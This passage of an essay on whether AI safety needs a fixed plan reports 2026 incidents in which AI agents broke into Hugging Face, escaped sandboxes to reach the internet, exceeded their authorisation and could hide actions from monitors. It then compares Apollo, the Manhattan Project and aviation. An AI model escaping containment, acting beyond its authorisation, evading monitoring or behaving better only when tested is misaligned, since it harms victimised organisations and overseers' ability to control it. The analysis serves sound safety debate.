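The report also casts doubt on people's ability to forecast, which the adaptive approach depends on. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who has thought carefully about these questions, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's range starts at 1.3. Mowshowitz says he wasn't surprised, but he notes that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that progress had jumped once,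 with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The change was clear only after METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

The public had worse information than Anthropic did. Anthropic issued a risk report in August, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which saw both the public and private versions, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A warning that stays inside one company is of little use to governments, which may need longer than anyone else to respond.

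### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

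OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the Hugging Face attack and, separately, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

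Less than a month later, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

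OpenAI also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (September 2026) in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, before any customer had the model.

Anthropic paused for a different reason. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also means none of them can gain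 much time by pausing alone.

OpenAI's two pauses had ended by October. Anthropic's delay was still running in early December, and Amodei said the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

### Caught in time, or corrected after harm

Supporters of adjusting can point to a year in which companies found serious failures and responded to them. Isolated computers had not been enough to contain OpenAI's models, so the company added other protections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring models across most uses, including every internal use that involved tools. That was about four months after the Hugging Face attack, so this remedy, at least, took much less than 18 months.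 OpenAI itself also discovered the September escape and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it looked for further flaws before restarting training. Nobody died in these incidents, and the field gained some people with experience of failure, whom Yudkowsky would call veterans.

Amodei's position depends on something like this reading. He argues that, with the right choices, developers can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this "the operational excellence theory of alignment". He concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts they will be enough for superintelligence.

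Critics can say that the same year's safeguards came after the harm. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents had attacked another company, and the security work that followed did not prevent the September escape. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

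California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. The number of incidents doesn't show how serious each one was. Soon afterwards, OpenAI gave four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, deep access to its models and systems. It linked this to the accord it signed at the White House in September.

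The critics are right about the order of events at OpenAI, but Anthropic's delay fits their account less well, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders never saw the original November start date and will not see the day training begins. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft, and that it kept releasing products in the meantime. Its author believes something was postponed, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, but doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much.

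For the first critical try, how people discovered these failures matters more than how quickly they fixed them. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems. Agents that attack a well-known company while still too weak to do irreversible damage give people an excellent warning, but a model that was deliberately waiting for an opportunity would avoid giving one. After its tests, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open what a more capable model might manage with some effort. The incidents of 2026 are therefore good evidence that companies can respond to conspicuous failures within months, but very little evidence about whether they would notice a failure that was hard to see.

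The two readings predict different things for 2027. If companies are learning to catch failures early, they should discover most new problems before the victims do. Serious incidents should become rarer relative to the amount of work agents do, and more pauses should begin because of a test result rather than a break-in. The outside groups now working at OpenAI should find fewer ways around its monitoring each time they look.

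If developers add safeguards only after harm occurs, we should expect each new generation of models to fail in some way they had not guarded against, and developers to then add a protection against that particular failure. Victims or outside investigators would often notice the failure first. Pauses would remain short and end close to schedule, especially when a rival was catching up.

Anthropic's decision in January will be an early but weak test. An extension would suggest that the company's safety standard has some influence on its decisions. If training starts on time, Anthropic may have met the standard or quietly lowered it, and outsiders won't be able to tell which unless it publishes beforehand what results it requires.

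## Whether large, difficult projects succeed because they had a plan

AI offers only a few years of evidence about planning, so people on both sides also argue from older projects. The LessWrong commenter who pressed Shah for a roadmap offered to bet that if the two of them picked three projects on the scale of the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, all three would turn out to have had an early, high-level list of things to try, even if many details changed later. The commenter had not checked, but gave odds of at least 10 to 1. Odds of 10 to 1 are fair if there is about a 91 per cent chance that all three projects had such a list, or about 97 per cent for each one if the three are independent.

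By this standard Google DeepMind also has a roadmap, as Shah replied, so the commenter could win the bet without showing that the company lacks anything Apollo had. It is more useful to ask whether the early lists contained the solutions that eventually worked, and what people did when their plans turned out to be wrong.

### Apollo

NASA had been considering a Moon landing for two years when President Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May 1961. A NASA committee had adopted it as the long-range aim of human spaceflight in June 1959, according to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*. In January 1961 Robert Seamans, the agency's general manager, asked a group under George Low for a plan. He told them to cover both a direct flight and routes on which spacecraft would meet in space, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. The group reported in February that a landing required no invention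 or breakthrough, could take place between 1968 and 1971, and would cost $7 billion. The date was right, but the final cost was about $25 billion.

NASA had three routes in view:

- In direct ascent, a huge rocket called Nova would launch one large spacecraft, which would land on the Moon and fly home.
- In Earth-orbit rendezvous, smaller rockets would carry the pieces of that spacecraft into orbit round the Earth, where they would join up before going to the Moon.
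- In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit round the Moon while a small lander took astronauts down and brought them back to it.

Hansen (1995) writes in *Enchanted Rendezvous* that NASA's managers already knew in January 1961 that they would have to choose among these. But when Kennedy spoke, NASA had not defined any of the vehicles well enough for a company to start building it, according to American Spacecraft's *Project Planning and Contracting*, which reprints part of NASA's official history.

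Seamans set up several committees to choose a route. William Fleming's group had about four weeks and chose direct ascent. *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing. Part I* (Fleming, 1961) set out a schedule of tasks leading to a first landing in 1967. Within a month of Kennedy's speech, NASA had a plan close to what the commenter wanted from Shah. But the plan relied on the Nova rocket, which NASA never built.

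Two later committees preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous. Bruce Lundin's group ranked lunar-orbit rendezvous a distant third. Donald Heaton's group refused to consider it, although one of its members, John Houbolt of NASA's Langley Research Center, was the idea's most persistent advocate. A colleague of Houbolt's had calculated in 1960 that leaving the equipment for the journey home in lunar orbit could cut the mission's weight by half or more, which would allow a smaller rocket. Critics thought the method was too dangerous. Laurence Loftin, who sat on Lundin's committee, later recalled their fear that an astronaut returning from the lunar surface, about 240,000 miles from Earth, "didn't get a second chance" to meet the main spacecraft.

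In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed his superiors and wrote to Seamans, afraid that he might lose his job over the letter. Seamans passed it on, and a newly hired engineer, Joseph Shea, had lunar-orbit rendezvous studied in more detail. According to Hansen, the group responsible for the spacecraft came to support the route early in 1962, partly because it could not find a way for astronauts to see where they were going while they landed the enormous vehicle that the other routes required. That June Wernher von Braun, who ran the centre that developed the big rockets, endorsed lunar-orbit rendezvous against the wishes of most of his staff. NASA's account dates the public announcement to 11 July 1962. Robert Gilruth, who led the spacecraft group, believed that the agency would have made the same choice without Houbolt, but Houbolt denied this.

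The commenter would win the bet on Apollo, because the route that succeeded was on the list before Kennedy spoke. However, Fleming's detailed plan got the main technical choice wrong, and NASA might well have missed Kennedy's deadline if it had kept to that plan. Most of the careful engineering that Dickens admires in Apollo came after NASA changed its mind. Low's group also had the great advantage of knowing it needed no breakthrough, whereas few alignment researchers would say that about superintelligence.

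### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with much less knowledge. It needed a material that could sustain a chain reaction and a design that would make it explode. One candidate, uranium-235, makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other, plutonium, was easier to separate, but scientists had discovered it only in 1941 and knew almost nothing about how it behaved.

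Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, recounts a meeting in October 1942 at which General Leslie Groves, the new head of the Manhattan Project, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent. They told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000 pounds. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. Scientists had drafted a construction programme that summer, but he soon found its dates wholly unrealistic.

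Groves and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, decided to pursue several methods at once. Conant had told Bush in the spring of 1942 that five methods looked equally promising, and that if they dropped some, they might unknowingly be left with a slower one. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they cared more about saving time than money. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) counts three routes to enriched uranium, two to plutonium and four bomb designs.

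Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, put most of its early effort into a gun that would fire one piece of material into another. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, also assigned a small group to study implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. He meant this mainly as a backup.

By the summer of 1944 the project was in serious trouble. None of its plants was enriching uranium enough. Plutonium from the new reactor also split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so in a gun-type bomb the chain reaction would start too soon and the bomb would fizzle. Lenfle points out that the leaders now had too little uranium to use their workable uranium design, and no workable design for the plutonium they had.

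Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion within two weeks. In June he had also suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before it went into the other plants. The leaders had rejected this method at the start, but Philip Abelson had been developing it separately for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. By the spring of 1945, uranium was passing in sequence through plants that used three methods, all of which had begun as rivals or been rejected. The implosion bomb worked in a test on 16 July 1945.

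The commenter would be right here too, since physicists had discussed both the gun and implosion designs at a seminar in July 1942, before Los Alamos existed. But no early list included combining the uranium enrichment methods, a step that very probably saved the uranium bomb.

### Parallel routes and somebody in charge

In *Lost Roots* (2010), Lenfle and Christoph Loch, another management scholar, argue that project managers have forgotten how the great projects of the 1940s and 1950s worked. The standard method today is to define the goal and the system first, then work in phases, with a decision at the end of each. The earlier projects aimed at things nobody yet knew how to do, and their managers ran trials in parallel and changed the solutions as they learned. Lenfle and Loch trace the modern preference for control to the American defence department in the 1960s, and say NASA's own rules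 helped entrench it. In a passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, they report that experienced managers react with distaste when they hear what really happened in the Manhattan Project.

This supports Shah against anyone who wants a fixed sequence of steps to superintelligence. It gives less support to people who want many groups to work without a common plan. Lenfle thinks such a project must have powerful managers in charge of the whole effort, because someone has to compare the routes, combine them and move people from one to another. Groves and Oppenheimer could do this because they had the full support of the American government.

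Both projects also benefited from people outside the main effort. Abelson worked for the Navy, and Houbolt was not in the group designing the spacecraft. AI safety has many people like them but nobody with Groves's authority. If research into models' internal workings became the only promising approach tomorrow, a company's chief executive could move its safety staff onto it within two weeks, but nobody could do the same for the whole field. Central authority has dangers too. NASA's committees nearly shut out the idea that worked, and Houbolt spent more than a year trying to get it a fair hearing.

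The Manhattan Project's methods also suited a race. Lenfle thinks its leaders would probably have done more basic research before building anything if they'd had more time. In 1959 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, similarly recommended parallel development when there is too little time to try the alternatives in turn, and more research first when there is less hurry. Someone who wants an international slowdown can therefore accept this history and still argue that AI researchers should use the extra years differently. RAND's economists also found that the benefit of adding trials fell quickly after the third or fourth.

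In one respect, the Manhattan Project is more like the AI companies' work on capabilities than like AI safety. Its leaders wanted to build something dangerous as fast as possible, so they skipped pilot plants and assumed success long before they had evidence. They had no agreed plan for how the world would live with the bomb. The Baruch Plan came only in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima.

### Air travel and startups

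Aviation has become very safe without a master plan. When an airliner crashes, investigators find out why and publish what they learn, and airlines, manufacturers and regulators elsewhere make changes. In 1954, for example, two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. British investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. Engineers around the world then knew much more about how to guard against metal fatigue.

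The many separate bodies that do this work are partly coordinated. Countries have agreed on common standards since the 1940s, and a national regulator can ground an aircraft without its maker's agreement. In the United States, the investigators can only recommend changes, and a separate agency decides whether to require them. Regulators can still be slow. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, they let the model keep flying and grounded it worldwide only after a second one crashed less than five months later.

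Startups, Shah's own example, usually have even less of a plan. Slack, the office messaging service, came from a company whose online game failed, but whose staff had built a good tool for talking to one another. A founder with a rigid five-year plan might have ignored the tool. But founders find out quickly when customers don't want a product, and AI developers would get no such signal from a model that hid its aims.

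The four cases differ in what kinds of plan people had and who could change them:

| Case | Plans | Who could change course | Main difference from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | End-state plan, roadmap and shared plan | NASA headquarters | A landing needed no breakthrough, and success would be obvious |
| Manhattan Project | Roadmap, backups and shared plan, but no plan for a world with the bomb | Groves and Oppenheimer | The aim was to build a dangerous thing, rather than to make one safe |
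| Aviation safety | Contingency plans and common standards | National regulators | Each crash teaches people who were not on board |
| Startups | Often a loose roadmap | Founders and investors | A failure mostly costs money |

Apollo, like aviation and startups, depended on failures that other people survived and could learn from. A fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew in it. NASA also practised rendezvous in Earth orbit in 1965 and 1966, before any crew had to do it near the Moon without a second chance. This is the best precedent for rehearsing a first critical try, but it worked because orbits around the Moon obey the same laws as orbits around the Earth. An AI, unlike a spacecraft, might notice that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

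### The projects people forget

The commenter named two famous successes, which is a poor way to find out whether planning works. Suppose that 90 of 100 ambitious projects start with a roadmap, and that roadmaps make no difference, so the success rate is one in ten with or without them. Nine of the ten successes will still have had a roadmap, and there is a 70 per cent chance that three successes picked at random will all have had one.

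People remember planned projects less well when they fail. In January 1971 President Nixon called for a concentrated effort to conquer cancer, like those that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. The money paid for a great deal of useful research, but cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers for artificial intelligence, but the project never had the commercial impact its planners hoped for. The Soviet Union also tried to land a person on the Moon, but its design bureaus competed for the work, and its N1 rocket failed on all four of its launches.

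The same bias makes adapting look more successful than it is. We hear about Slack, but seldom about companies that changed direction and failed anyway. Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project partly because it was already the standard example of the power of trying several approaches at once. His study is good evidence of how a backup saved one project, because he can trace what Oppenheimer did month by month. It can't show how often backups save projects, or how many projects ran out of money because they paid for too many backups.

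A fairer bet would use a list of projects made before their results were known, such as every research project above a certain cost that a government approved in the 1960s. Shah and the commenter could then compare the success rates of projects with and without detailed early plans. They would still learn little about a project whose first serious failure could kill everyone, because no project on the list would have failed in that way.
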